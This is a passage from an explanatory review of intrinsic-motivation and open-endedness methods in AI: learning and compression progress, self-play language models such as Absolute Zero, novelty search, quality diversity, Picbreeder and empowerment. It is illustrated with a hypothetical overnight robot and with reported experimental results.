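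A simpler design would keep a copy of the old predictor and compare it directly with the new one. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* proves that this comparison can be negative even when the model has learned something. Using the average old error prevents this, assuming the noise follows a bell curve and is independent across observations.

The logarithm makes the reward depend on the proportion by which the error falls, which would change the overnight robot's ranking. Between the first two visits, the cups' error falls to a third of its starting value and the device's falls to five-eighths, so the cups would earn more. After the third visit, the device would again earn more. Neither measure is obviously right, and a programmer has to choose.

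The first test used the pairs of handwritten digits on which Mavor-Parker and colleagues had tried their noise-subtracting method. The new method's rewards for the predictable and random pairs both reached zero after about 150 training steps. The noise-subtracting method took about 400 steps and until then rewarded the two kinds differently, which could temporarily draw an agent towards the noise.

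The next test was a 3D maze with 2,176 places to visit. With a wall of flickering pixels in the middle room, agents using the new method reached 1,434 places on average. In a version where agents saw a random photograph instead of the maze whenever they stood idle, they reached 1,340. The new method did better than every competing method in both cases, but in the maze without noise, a method that rewards distance from earlier observations did slightly better.

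A similar trade-off appeared in Mountain Car, a simulation in which a car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The noisy version had an extra control that froze the car and displayed random numbers. The table gives the share of possible positions and speeds that each method reached.

| Reward | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning Progress Monitoring | 76.5% | 67.0% |
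| Disagreement within an ensemble | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Prediction error on inverse-dynamics features | 90.9% | 12.8% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Prediction error minus estimated noise | 33.0% | 13.2% |

Learning Progress Monitoring had the smallest drop in performance when noise was present, but without noise it did much worse than the best methods. Its lead over the ensemble is uncertain because it rests on only five runs, which varied widely. In Montezuma's Revenge, Learning Progress Monitoring began scoring within 20 million steps, while random network distillation needed at least 40 million.

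### Compression progress

Unlike learning progress, Schmidhuber's later idea of compression progress takes into account the size of the model that makes the predictions. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (Herrmann and Schmidhuber, 2026) defines this progress as the reduction in the total bits needed to describe the model and then the data using the model.

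Suppose the device in the overnight building has produced 300 readings, each on or off. Writing them all out takes 300 bits. The robot then notices that they repeat the pattern on, on, off, with five exceptions. If stating the pattern takes 40 bits and locating each exception takes 9, the description shrinks to 85 bits and the robot gets a reward of 215, one for each bit saved. Later it discovers that the exceptions fall on every sixtieth reading. A 15-bit rule replaces the 45 bits used to locate them, which shortens the description to 55 bits and brings a further reward of 30. If no shorter description exists, the robot gets no more reward.

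A robot that memorised all 300 readings would also predict the record perfectly, and it would receive a learning-progress reward for doing so. It would make no compression progress, because the memorised list would take 300 bits. It would also make no compression progress on 300 readings of static, which contain no pattern that would save more bits than are needed to describe it.

### Forecasting progress

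The agent receives both rewards only after it has done the learning. The robot has to study the device, and a company has to train on a dataset, to find out whether the effort was worthwhile. Herrmann and Schmidhuber argue that a system with countless options needs to predict this before it commits its effort. They point out that in everyday speech, people call something interesting when they suspect there is more to learn about it.

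An agent could learn to make such forecasts, but each training example would require a full round of training. The examples would also go out of date as the agent learned, since there is less left to learn from a puzzle once the agent has solved half of it. So Herrmann and Schmidhuber ask whether an agent could forecast progress from its record of past progress alone. They doubt that a language model's estimates of what people find interesting could serve as forecasts in areas people haven't explored.

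They imagine a search through more and more complex models of the same data. Occasionally a more complex model pays for itself by making the total description shorter, which they call a drop. The stagnation length, s, is how many bits of complexity the search has added since the last drop. They prove that the probability of another drop is roughly:

P(another drop) ≈ 2^(−s)

Each further bit of stagnation halves the chance, so after 10 bits it is about one in a thousand. The expected future saving shrinks at the same rate. Both figures leave out a correction that depends on the length of the data. The size and number of earlier drops hardly matter compared with how recent the last one was, whereas many practical systems rely mainly on the size of recent progress.

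The proof depends on what kind of data the world is likely to contain. Herrmann and Schmidhuber compare three assumptions. The first is that the data are like what a monkey might type at random. The second is that the monkey types a computer program and the data are its output, so there is more hidden structure to find. When the current description is 41 bits longer than the complexity the search has reached, another drop is about 40 times as likely under the second assumption as under the first, and the expected saving is about 410 times as large. The third assumption also makes data less likely if they take a long time to compute, which reduces the expected further progress to practically zero.

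In the theorems, each bit of complexity corresponds to an enormous increase in computing time. The conversion uses the busy beaver function, which gives the longest time a program of a given length can run before stopping. This function grows faster than any function a computer can calculate, so no real search would ever run for as long as the proof requires.

Herrmann and Schmidhuber therefore tested the idea on three very simple kinds of computer. A tag system repeatedly deletes symbols from the front of a string and adds others to the end. Rule 110 updates a row of cells, turning each one on or off based on its current state and those of its two neighbours. Brainfuck is a programming language with only eight instructions, of which they used seven. They ran every program up to a chosen length for at most 100,000 steps, which came to about 120 million tag systems, 34 million starting patterns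 for Rule 110 and 2.3 billion Brainfuck programs.

Different programs often produced the same output, so the researchers could see how much shorter the best program for each output became as they allowed more steps. On all three kinds of computer, the more steps had passed since the last saving, the smaller the average saving still to come. The third assumption was less pessimistic than the theory had predicted, especially for Rule 110.

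These tests make the recency rule more credible, but they use the outputs of tiny programs and involve no learning system. Herrmann and Schmidhuber also expect the rule to work less well for subjects such as weather and living organisms, where each discovery tends to reveal further puzzles. A long history of discoveries would then be a better guide than the latest gap, and an agent that followed the recency rule might give up too soon.

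### Language models that set their own problems

Developers of language models have been using difficulty, which is easier to measure, in place of a forecast of learning progress. A model has little to learn from a problem it always or never solves, so they reward a proposer for inventing problems that the model solves only some of the time.

The best-known example is the system that Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained. One language model both proposes and solves programming tasks, and the programming language Python checks them. Each task consists of a program, an input and an output, with one of the three hidden. The solver has to work out the output from the program and the input, find an input that gives a certain output, or write the program from examples. The model attempts each task several times, and its success rate, s, determines the proposer's reward:

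r = 0 if s = 0 or s = 1; otherwise r = 1 − s

The proposer earns a reward of 0.5 if the solver succeeds in four attempts out of eight, and 0.875 if it succeeds in only one. The rule gives the highest reward to tasks that the solver nearly always fails, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty.

The rule also measures difficulty at a single moment, not learning progress. A model guessing coin flips will always be right about half the time, so coin flips would keep earning a reward of about 0.5. Zhao and colleagues exclude most such tasks by running each program twice and rejecting it if the outputs differ. But a deterministic program passes this check even if it scrambles its input so thoroughly that the solver can only guess whether the answer is yes or no.

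Training raised the average score of a model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) from 40.2 to 50.4 on tests of mathematics and coding. That was 1.8 points above the best comparable model at the time, and the comparison models had trained on problems that people had selected. Versions with 3 billion and 14 billion parameters gained 5.7 and 13.2 points.

It is less clear how much the reward for good problems contributed. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver, the average fell by just 1.4 points, from 46.8 to 45.4. It fell by 3 points when they stopped showing the proposer its earlier tasks, which it normally sees along with an instruction to produce something different. Training the proposer mattered more in a related system for agents that search for information. *Search Self-play* (2025) reports that a solver facing a fixed proposer soon levelled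 off at a reward of about 0.9, and that training both together worked better.

"Zero" in the name means that the self-play training used no problems written by people. But the starting models, from the Qwen and Llama families, had already learned from large amounts of human text and code, and the stronger ones gained more from the training. People also chose programming as the subject and wrote the instructions, which ask for creative and challenging tasks. Much of the system's relevance therefore comes from people. However, more human input did not help in one test, where starting the process with programming exercises from the website LeetCode gave no lasting advantage in coding and made the model worse at mathematics.

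Other developers have applied similar methods to mathematical conjectures and to ordinary maths questions. R-Zero, which works on maths questions, has no outside checker, so it treats the solver's most common answer as correct and rewards the proposer when about half of the solver's attempts give that answer. Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026) found in *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* that R-Zero's proposer settled on a few question templates, with nearly all the loss of variety occurring between the first and second rounds. An 8-billion-parameter solver averaged 38.9% on maths tests before training and 39.4% after five rounds.

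Dineen and colleagues kept the questions varied by blocking a random quarter of the proposer's vocabulary, with a new selection for each batch. This raised the solver's average to 43.8%, an improvement on using only the reward designed to find useful problems. With a 4-billion-parameter model, blocking a quarter gave worse results than blocking nothing, but blocking 15% helped slightly.

Variety in wording can also hide repetition. *R-Diverse* (2026) describes proposers whose questions look different while the solver keeps practising the same few patterns. According to *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026), in subjects where no program can check the answers, proposers tend to favour tidy tasks like those in their original training data and neglect rarer ones, such as tasks involving subtle metaphors. This is a serious weakness in a method meant to work without guidance from human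 precedent.

In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) followed R-Zero for 15 rounds. After each round, they trained a small language model on that round's questions and answers, then measured how much worse it predicted the next round's. The difference reached zero at round 3. The solver's accuracy peaked at round 4 and began to decline at round 9. Wang and colleagues call the difference learnable information, although a batch of random text would also score highly.

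Epiplexity is a better measure of what a learner can absorb. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) estimate it in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* by adding up how much worse a model predicts each piece of text when first given it than after training. This is close to learning progress summed over a dataset, and random text scores low because training doesn't improve the model's predictions of it. When the researchers repeated Absolute Zero's kind of training, the epiplexity of the tasks swung up and down instead of rising.

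Liu and colleagues argue that a closed loop eventually runs out of new information, because proposing, solving and checking all rework what is already in the same trained model. They recommend letting the system seek out new material. Another option is to reward the proposer directly for epiplexity. *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) reports that a text generator trained this way produced more useful training data than one without this training.

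### Learnable but trivial tasks

Even a perfect measure of learning would face the objection that endlessly many learnable things are not worth learning. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that learnable information may not help with any task. Zhao and colleagues saw a crude version of the problem when they asked their proposer to build new programs from old ones. The proposer often wrote a program that just ran the old one and returned the result, so they dropped the idea.

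The cups are a harder case, because the robot learns something from each arrangement and earns a total of 0.25 for it. Its error on the device started at 0.80 and can't fall below zero, so it can never earn more than 0.80 from the device. It earns 1.00 from four arrangements of cups. A robot that maximised learning progress might well begin with the device but, like one that subtracted the noise, it would end up rearranging cups.

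One reply is to reward compression progress, the number of bits the robot saves by finding a shorter description of what it has seen. Suppose an image of the shelf takes 1,000 bits to store. The robot learns a general model of how cups look from any angle, which takes 400 bits, and then needs only 30 more to record where the cups are. The description shrinks from 1,000 bits to 430, so the robot earns a reward of 570. When it rearranges the cups, the model already covers their appearance, and the new positions take another 30 bits. Those positions are arbitrary and can't be compressed, so the second arrangement earns nothing.

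This reply works only if the robot finds the general model. The errors in the table return to 0.30 each time because the robot learns every arrangement from scratch, and a robot that can only learn this way could keep earning rewards from the cups. No program can calculate the shortest possible description of arbitrary data, so a real agent has to rely on whatever patterns its learning method finds.

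The reply also gives the robot a reason to prefer some discoveries to others. Herrmann and Schmidhuber consider a new object most interesting when it helps to compress what the system already knows. Suppose the device turns out to measure water pressure, and its rule also predicts when the leak will drip. The robot can then shorten its old record of the drips as well as its record of the device, whereas learning one more arrangement of cups shortens no other record.

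A discovery can explain a great deal and still be useless. Herrmann and Schmidhuber give the Mandelbrot set, an infinitely detailed shape produced by a short formula, as an example of something with regularities at every scale. A robot that could draw it might make compression progress all night while water from a leak reached its charger. Learning that the charger was about to fail would earn the robot little reward, because its record of the leak is already short and the knowledge would save very few bits.

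## Novelty search and open-ended evolution

Curiosity and learning-progress rewards depend on a model that the agent trains as it explores. Novelty search instead compares each candidate's behaviour with that of earlier candidates, without using such a model.

An ordinary evolutionary algorithm starts with a population of random designs, such as small neural networks that steer a robot. It gives each design a score called fitness, which usually measures how close the design came to a goal. Then it copies the best designs with small random changes and repeats the process. In *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty*, Lehman and Stanley (2008) replaced the fitness score with a novelty score and kept the rest of the algorithm the same.

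### How the algorithm works

1. The program runs each candidate and records its behaviour description, the measurements by which it will compare behaviours. For a robot in a maze, this could be the point where the robot ends up.
2. It finds the k most similar behaviours in the current population and in an archive of earlier candidates that were unusual when they first appeared.
3. It averages the distances to those k neighbours, which gives the novelty score.
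4. If the score is above a threshold, the candidate joins the archive.
5. The highest-scoring candidates reproduce with small changes, and the program returns to the first step.

As a formula, the novelty of a candidate x is:

ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μ_k)]

Here μ₁ to μ_k are the k nearest neighbours and dist is the distance between two behaviour descriptions.

Suppose k is 2 and three archived robots ended at (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1). A new robot that ends at (1,1) is 1 unit from each of its two nearest neighbours, so it scores 1. A robot that ends at (4,0) is 3 units from one neighbour and 4 from the next, so it scores 3.5 and is more likely to reproduce.

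Suppose the programmer instead describes behaviour by the battery charge left at the end. The archived robots finished with 80%, 78% and 74% charge. The robot at (1,1) wasted power pushing against a wall, while the other rolled along easily.

| End point | Novelty by position | Charge left | Novelty by charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | 1 | 30% | 46 |
| (4,0) | 3.5 | 76% | 2 |

The ranking reverses although neither robot did anything different. In the overnight building, if behaviour were described by the robot's position, the leak would count only as another place visited. If it were described by the layout of the cups, the robot could keep producing new behaviours all night. If it were described by the robot's last camera image, the screen of static would look new every time. *A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence* (2026) notes that novelty search is prone to this version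 of the noisy-TV problem.

### Mazes and a walking robot

Lehman and Stanley first tested the method on a simulated robot in two mazes. The robot had six sensors for nearby obstacles and four that worked as a compass pointing to the goal. It had 400 time steps to get within five units of the goal. Each run allowed up to 250,000 evaluations, each a trial of one candidate. The researchers compared selecting candidates by the novelty of the robot's end point, by that point's straight-line distance from the goal, and at random, keeping everything else the same.

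| Selection | Medium maze: runs solved | Medium maze: average evaluations | Hard maze: runs solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 18,274 | 39 of 40 |
| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 | 56,334 | 3 of 40 |
| Random | 21 of 40 | not given | 4 of 40 |

In the hard maze, novelty search needed 35,109 evaluations on average when it succeeded. In the medium maze, its successful networks were also simpler, with about 25 connections on average, compared with about 67 for those from goal-based search.

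In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) added a harder problem, in which a simulated two-legged robot had 15 seconds to walk as far as it could. Its network's only two inputs indicated whether each foot was touching the ground. The fitness score was based on distance travelled. Novelty search instead compared the position of the robot's centre of mass, recorded once a second, so falling over in a new way counted as much as walking well. Over 50 runs, novelty search produced robots that travelled 4.04 metres on average, compared with 2.88 metres for the fitness score. The best robot from novelty search travelled 13.7 metres, and the best from the fitness score travelled 6.8 metres.

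The walking result is harder to dismiss than the maze result, because walking is a standard test, whereas Lehman and Stanley designed the mazes with misleading dead ends. However, they left out the aids that engineers usually give an evolving walker, such as enforced symmetry or an easier starting task. The experiment therefore compares novelty with an unaided objective, not with the best that engineers can do with a goal.

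The goal had some influence on novelty search too. The program checked whether each candidate had solved the maze so that it could stop when one did. The researchers also described behaviour by position, and solving the maze meant reaching a particular position.

### Why objectives can mislead

Lehman and Stanley call a problem deceptive when a reasonable evolutionary algorithm that follows the objective will not reach that objective in a reasonable time. In the hard maze, some dead ends lead close to the goal. A robot stuck in one of them scores higher than a robot that has started on the long way round, so the algorithm keeps the stuck robot and discards the one that was making progress. Similarly, a robot that lunges forward and falls may travel further than one that swings its legs rhythmically and falls at once, even though walking requires that rhythm.

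They extend this into an argument about ambitious goals. A complex result usually depends on earlier steps, which they call stepping stones, and these often don't resemble the result. Selecting for closeness to the goal therefore discards many of them. The more ambitious the goal, the less anyone knows about the steps in advance, and the harder it is to write a score that rewards them. Novelty search keeps a stepping stone simply because it differs from what came before.

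A better score, one that measured distance along the corridors instead of in a straight line, would not reward dead ends. But writing that score requires a map of the maze, and no equivalent map exists for a problem nobody has solved. The argument is therefore strongest in unexplored areas, where a system also most needs a substitute for human guidance.

The case for novelty is weaker. Novelty search keeps the useful stepping stones by keeping almost everything, so the number of possible behaviours must be manageable. Lehman and Stanley themselves warn against concluding that novelty search is "better" than searching for an objective.

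*Cultivating Machine Intelligence* (2026) objects that novelty search only replaces one objective with another. This is true in that the program still maximises a number, but the number contains no information about where the goal is, and a dead end scores lower once a few robots have visited it. The objection matters more for the question of where a system's standards come from, because the designer still decides which differences count, even though they no longer define success.

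### When being different is not enough

Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls from the hard maze so that robots could wander off into empty space. Novelty search then solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs, and searching for the goal solved it in 2. A robot could reach a new end point by leaving in a slightly different direction, without any skill at navigating the maze. In the original experiment, the walls had limited which end points a robot could reach.

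A large behaviour space isn't always a problem. When the researchers recorded the robot's position 200 times in each trial, making the description 400 numbers long, performance in the enclosed maze hardly changed. They suggest this is because their algorithm starts with very small networks and adds to them gradually, so it tries simple behaviours before chaotic ones. Coarse descriptions also worked, although the program took about three times as long to find solutions when it could distinguish only 16 squares of the maze.

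Novelty search did worse when the description of behaviour treated very different behaviours as the same. When the researchers described each robot only by its distance from the goal, novelty search succeeded in 11 of 40 runs. Two robots at the same distance could be in a dead end and on the right path, respectively. To choose a good description, a person needs some idea of which differences in behaviour could prove useful.

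Objectives have clear advantages when they are not deceptive. In a maze without misleading dead ends, rewarding a shorter straight-line distance to the goal leads the search steadily to it, while novelty search also explores other parts of the maze. Novelty search also does not select for better versions of a solution it has already found. Lehman and Stanley describe a replication by Jean-Baptiste Mouret in which novelty alone found solutions fastest, but novelty combined with fitness found more exact ones. They also expect novelty search to work poorly for pattern classification, because nothing comparable to walls or physics limits the possible behaviours.

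Researchers now often combine novelty search with search for an objective. *Novelty Search with Cross-Task Collaborative Discovery* (2026) distinguishes pure novelty search from a form that adds the novelty score to an objective score. It reports that searching several tasks together finds more novel solutions than searching one task at a time.

A more novel solution is not necessarily more interesting. After a robot has solved the maze, novelty search can keep evolving robots that stop in slightly different places. Lehman and Stanley concede that a human observer would find this "underwhelming", and they leave the gap between complicated and interesting behaviour as an open problem. The overnight robot has the same problem, since it could rearrange the cups for ever.

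### Quality diversity and POET

One response is to search for behaviours that are good as well as different. Quality-diversity methods divide the space of behaviours into regions and look for the best performer in each. *Quality Diversity* (2016) describes two of them. Novelty search with local competition rewards a candidate for being different and for outperforming others that behave similarly. MAP-Elites keeps a grid with one cell for each kind of behaviour. It changes an existing candidate at random, finds the cell that matches the new candidate's behaviour, and keeps the new candidate if the cell is empty or if it performs better than the candidate already there.

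If a MAP-Elites grid sorts simulated creatures by height and number of legs, and performance is walking speed, a slow six-legged creature survives until a faster six-legged creature of similar height appears, even if every two-legged creature outruns it. Researchers have used MAP-Elites to collect many gaits for one robot, so that it can switch if damage makes its usual gait fail.

The choice of behaviour description also matters here. *Quality Diversity* calls a description aligned when finding new behaviours tends to improve performance too, as with end points in a maze. Descriptions that interest people are usually not aligned. For example, searching for creatures with different numbers of legs does not by itself make them walk well, so the performance score has to select for walking. In a quality-diversity method, people therefore decide both what counts as different and what counts as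 good.

These methods search a fixed world, whereas POET, the Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer, also changes the world. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) describes POET as training a population of agents, each paired with its own terrain. POET makes small random changes to the terrains and uses a quality-diversity method to look for ones that are challenging and that separate strong agents from weak ones. It occasionally moves agents between terrains.

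The transfers let an agent use a skill it acquired for a different purpose. As a result, POET's agents eventually solved terrains that direct training could not. This supports the argument about stepping stones, since an agent trained only on the final terrain would never have practised on the ones that helped. But the designers decided what a terrain could contain, and Hughes and colleagues expect POET to stop producing anything new once its agents can cross every terrain it can build.

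### Minimal criteria

Another response to trivial variety is to set a minimal criterion, a condition that a candidate must meet to reproduce, with nothing else rewarded. *Revising The Evolutionary Computation Abstraction* bases the idea on a view of natural evolution as a process that finds many ways to survive and reproduce. Beetles and oak trees both do this, and neither has to be better at it than the other.

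Adding a minimal criterion to novelty search removes behaviours that are new but useless, such as wandering away from the maze. Choosing a helpful criterion is difficult. If it is too strict, nothing in the first population meets it and evolution can't start. *Minimal Criterion Coevolution* (2017) uses no behaviour description or archive. It evolves mazes together with the agents that navigate them, under a minimal criterion, and a single run produced a wide range of mazes and successful routes through them. This removes the human choice of how to describe behaviour, though people still wrote the criterion.

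Sharma (2026) came closer to natural evolution in *Genesis* by gradually removing the fitness score from a simulated population until candidates survived only if they met resource limits. Longer genomes used more energy, and where candidates competed, the program compared them on traits such as energy efficiency. Sharma counted a run as active if at least a tenth of the changes to its genomes typically lasted more than 500 generations. By that measure, 7 of 12 runs stayed active after the fitness score was removed, significantly more than with novelty search, MAP-Elites or two simpler methods.

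With only 12 runs, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 30% to 83%. The survival condition kept evolution going in some runs, but the complexity of the organisms levelled off in every successful run. Sharma then let organisms alter their surroundings by leaving lasting chemical traces. In twenty further runs of 50,000 generations each, they became no more complex than organisms in a control that used the same energy but left no traces.

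### Whether a survival condition puts anything at stake

Soros, Cheney and Stanley (2016) point out in *How the Strictness of the Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution* that survival is only one of many possible minimal criteria. A criterion of survival sounds like the stakes that living things have, but a simulation can use a different one. On Earth, an organism has to survive and physically copy itself. In the simulated world Chromaria, a creature only has to plant itself somewhere with colours similar to its own, and the software then creates the offspring.

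A creature in Chromaria that settles in the wrong place has no descendants, but it was never doing anything to keep itself in existence. Reproduction and survival are separate in animals too. A mule can starve even though it is almost always sterile, and a Pacific salmon dies soon after it spawns, even though it has met the criterion of reproducing. If stakes come from precariousness, as Jonas and his successors hold, a condition on reproduction doesn't give an individual stakes.

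A lineage is a better candidate for having stakes, because it continues only as long as its members keep meeting the criterion. This is something like the "being by doing" that Froese and Ziemke attribute to organisms. But they also require adaptivity, which means that the system detects when it is approaching a limit and acts to turn back. A lineage cannot detect that it is about to die out. Its members vary at random, and some variants happen to survive. On this account, a lineage can end without that being bad for it.

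A precarious system has to keep itself going, whereas Sharma's population lasted mainly because the software kept intervening. Sharma's organisms have an energy budget, which makes them look more precarious than Chromaria's, but the software eased or tightened the limits to keep roughly 70% to 90% of the population viable. It also brought back archived genomes when variety ran low. When Sharma removed either aid, the share of runs that failed rose from 42% to over 90%.

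Selection for survival might still eventually produce individuals with stakes of their own, as evolution on Earth presumably did. But evolution worked on organisms whose chemistry runs down without constant upkeep, and selection for survival did not create that need for upkeep. Rewarding an individual agent for staying alive is a separate approach with its own problems.

### Picbreeder

*Picbreeder* (Secretan, Beato and colleagues, 2011) describes a website of the same name, opened in 2007, where people bred pictures by selecting the ones they liked. A visitor chose from 15 images, and the software produced 15 new images by combining and slightly changing the chosen ones. When visitors were satisfied with an image, they published it, and anyone else could then branch it, which meant using it as the starting point for a new line.

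A small neural network generated each image by calculating each point's brightness from its coordinates and its distance from the centre. The networks began with very few connections, so the first images were simple gradients and blobs, but the networks grew over the generations. By August 2010, visitors had published over 7,500 images, including recognisable faces, insects, cars and a skull.

A typical session lasted about 20 generations, but the average image had about 151 generations behind it, because 88% of the images branched from an earlier one. Highly rated images were more likely than others to have highly rated offspring, but most highly rated images came from parents that were not highly rated. If the site had kept only its highly rated images, it would have lost the ancestors of most of its later successes.

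Visitors who wanted a particular picture, such as a butterfly, were usually disappointed. Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, tested this by using six of the site's images as targets. They kept the same evolutionary algorithm and kind of network, but replaced the visitors with a fitness score for how closely each new image matched the target. They also increased the population from 15 to 150 and ran the algorithm 20 times per target, for up to 30,000 generations each time.

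| Target | Runs that reached it | Average generations when successful | Generations in Picbreeder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern | 14 | 3,774 | 1 |
| Crescent | 11 | 3,500 | 12 |
| Eye | 1 | 4,840 | 12 |
| Warp | 0 | none succeeded | 5 |
| Butterfly | 0 | none succeeded | 90 |
| Skull | 0 | none succeeded | 74 |

The successful runs also produced needlessly complex networks. The re-evolved crescents used about 26 connections, while the original used 7. Woolley and Stanley explain both results by the stepping stones. The skull's ancestors looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish, and visitors kept each one because they found it appealing in itself. Selecting images by their resemblance to a skull would have eliminated these ancestors, and measuring that resemblance more accurately would have made their elimination more likely.

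The comparison is uneven because Picbreeder only had to produce some appealing image, and the skull was one of thousands, whereas the new runs had to produce that exact skull, which is a much harder task. Woolley and Stanley acknowledge that the site found the skull only once, and reply that its real achievement was to keep producing interesting images of some kind. That seems right, but it means the experiment shows more about how hard it is to reach a chosen target than about the harm of having goals.

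Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues note in *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) that evolving towards a single target fails, but that gradient descent on a network with a fixed structure reproduces the target images well. Gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, calculates which small changes would reduce the error. The targets were therefore deceptive for this kind of evolutionary search, but not for every method that pursues an objective.

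Earle and colleagues also rebuilt Picbreeder, replacing its human visitors with AI models that can interpret images. Over 2,000 sessions, the human collection remained ahead on most measures of quality and variety. The models tended to keep choosing the same images and often published dozens of near-copies. Giving them up to 1,000 different personalities brought them roughly level with people on two measures, the range of recognisable objects and the variety of what the images depicted. But 10% to 20% of the images in these collections were patterns that nobody could interpret, and these still scored well for variety.

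### Open-ended for whom?

A measure of variety that rewards uninterpretable patterns is a poor guide to what people valued in Picbreeder. Hughes and colleagues propose a definition meant to exclude such cases, in which a system is open-ended for an observer if its output is both novel and learnable to that observer.

The observer sees a sequence of products, which Hughes and colleagues call artifacts, and tries to predict the later ones. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting artifact T after seeing everything up to time t. The definition has two conditions, where E stands for the average over chance:

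- Novelty: for every t and every T after t, there is a still later T′ with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].
- Learnability: for every t, t′ and T with t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

The first condition means that an observer who stopped learning today would always have a harder-to-predict artifact still to come. The second means that seeing more past artifacts always helps the observer predict later ones. Taken literally, the second condition is very strict, because every extra artifact has to improve every later prediction.

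Static on a television fails the first condition because the observer soon learns that every pattern is equally likely, and after that no pattern is harder to predict than any other. A television that keeps switching to arbitrary new channels fails the second condition because the earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one. The near-identical end points in a closed maze also lose their novelty once the observer has learned how the robots tend to spread out.

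The same system can be open-ended for one observer and not for another. Hughes and colleagues imagine a system that designs aircraft. A mouse would find the designs new but could learn nothing from them. A student of aerospace engineering would find them both new and learnable. An alien who knew far more would understand them at once and find nothing new. Whether a system is open-ended also depends on the time span considered. AdA, an agent that Google DeepMind trained on a pool of 25 billion possible tasks in a simulated 3D world, kept acquiring surprising skills for about a month before the novelty levelled off.

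The definition accounts for what is interesting only through the error measure, which reflects the observer's choice of which features of an artifact are worth predicting. Someone who cares only about the colours of the overnight robot's cups would soon find the shelf dull, while a mathematician might study the arrangements for years. Hughes and colleagues treat humans as the most important observers because they think AI research should produce things of value to people. This narrows the search a great deal, and it means that people, rather than the system, determine what is relevant.

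If a system's discoveries became too complicated for anyone to follow, they would stop being learnable, and the system would no longer be open-ended for people even if it kept making discoveries. Hughes and colleagues accept this consequence. They argue that people cannot oversee a system they don't understand, so its designers should aim to keep it understandable to human observers as it makes new discoveries.

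However, the definition requires only a human observer who can learn, not human precedent for what is important. Nobody in the overnight building knows what the undocumented device measures, but its owner could still watch the readings, be surprised by them and gradually learn to predict them.

People are too slow to watch everything a program produces, so Hughes and colleagues suggest building a proxy observer into the system. *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) judges simulated life forms with CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. A simulation scores higher the less each frame resembles earlier frames in CLIP's representation. Using a second model to generate the next target for the simulation to evolve towards raised this score slightly, by 0.009. But CLIP learns nothing from the frames it compares, so the score covers only the novelty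 half of the definition. Which differences count towards the score also depends on CLIP's training data, which consists of pictures that people had already taken and described.

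## Empowerment and survival needs as rewards

Two kinds of reward depend on what the leak could do to the overnight robot, unlike rewards for surprise, learning or novelty. One measures how much control the robot has over what happens next. The other measures how far its battery charge, or some other internal quantity, is from the level it should be at.

### Measuring control in bits

Empowerment is how much an agent's actions could influence what it later senses. In *Empowerment*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) introduce the idea by asking whether it is better to own a corkscrew. Most people would say yes, even if they had no bottle to open and had not worked out how a corkscrew affects their chances of survival. Salge and colleagues suggest that being prepared stands in for those chances, which no animal could calculate directly.

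The definition treats the link between actions and later sensations as a communication channel. Empowerment is the channel's capacity, the most information that could pass through it:

E(s) = max over p(a) of [ H(S′) − H(S′ | A) ]

Here s is the agent's current situation, A is its action, S′ is what it senses afterwards, and p(a) is a possible set of probabilities for choosing each action. H is entropy, measured in bits. The first term is large when the agent could end up sensing many different things. The second subtracts the uncertainty left once the action is known. If each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different results.

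Suppose the robot has a charged battery and can go to the screen, the device, the shelf or the dark corner, and its sensors can tell the four apart. Its empowerment is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If the leak floods the charging point and the battery runs flat, every command leads to the same outcome, so empowerment falls to log₂ 1, or 0 bits. A robot that compares these two futures has a reason to deal with the leak, perhaps by putting one of the cups under it, even though nobody has told it that the charger matters. The static adds no empowerment, because the robot's actions don't affect its endlessly changing images, so the two terms of the formula cancel.

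The robot has to look far enough ahead for this to work. Over the next minute it has the same four options whether or not the charger is getting wet. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, gives a small example of what a short horizon misses. An agent chooses 0 or 1 twice, and the environment then displays a 1 only if the two choices differed. The result can't be predicted from either choice alone, so empowerment is zero when measured one step at a time and 1 bit when measured over both steps. Longer horizons take much more computation, since four actions over ten steps make more than a million sequences.

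The robot also needs to know that water damages chargers. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, distinguish objective empowerment, calculated from how the environment really works, from subjective empowerment, calculated from the agent's beliefs. A robot that didn't know what water does would still calculate its empowerment as 2 bits until the battery failed. Maximising empowerment also gives it little reason to find out. Salge and colleagues say the measure isn't designed for exploration, and that an agent can have high empowerment while knowing little about its surroundings. They regard empowerment as a complement to curiosity.

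### Options that are not worth having

The shelf of cups is a problem for empowerment too. If the robot can put five cups in any order, it has 120 possible arrangements, or about 6.9 bits. A robot that maximised empowerment over a horizon long enough to rearrange them, but too short for its battery to run flat, would stay by the shelf. It wouldn't even need to move the cups, because empowerment measures only what the robot could do.

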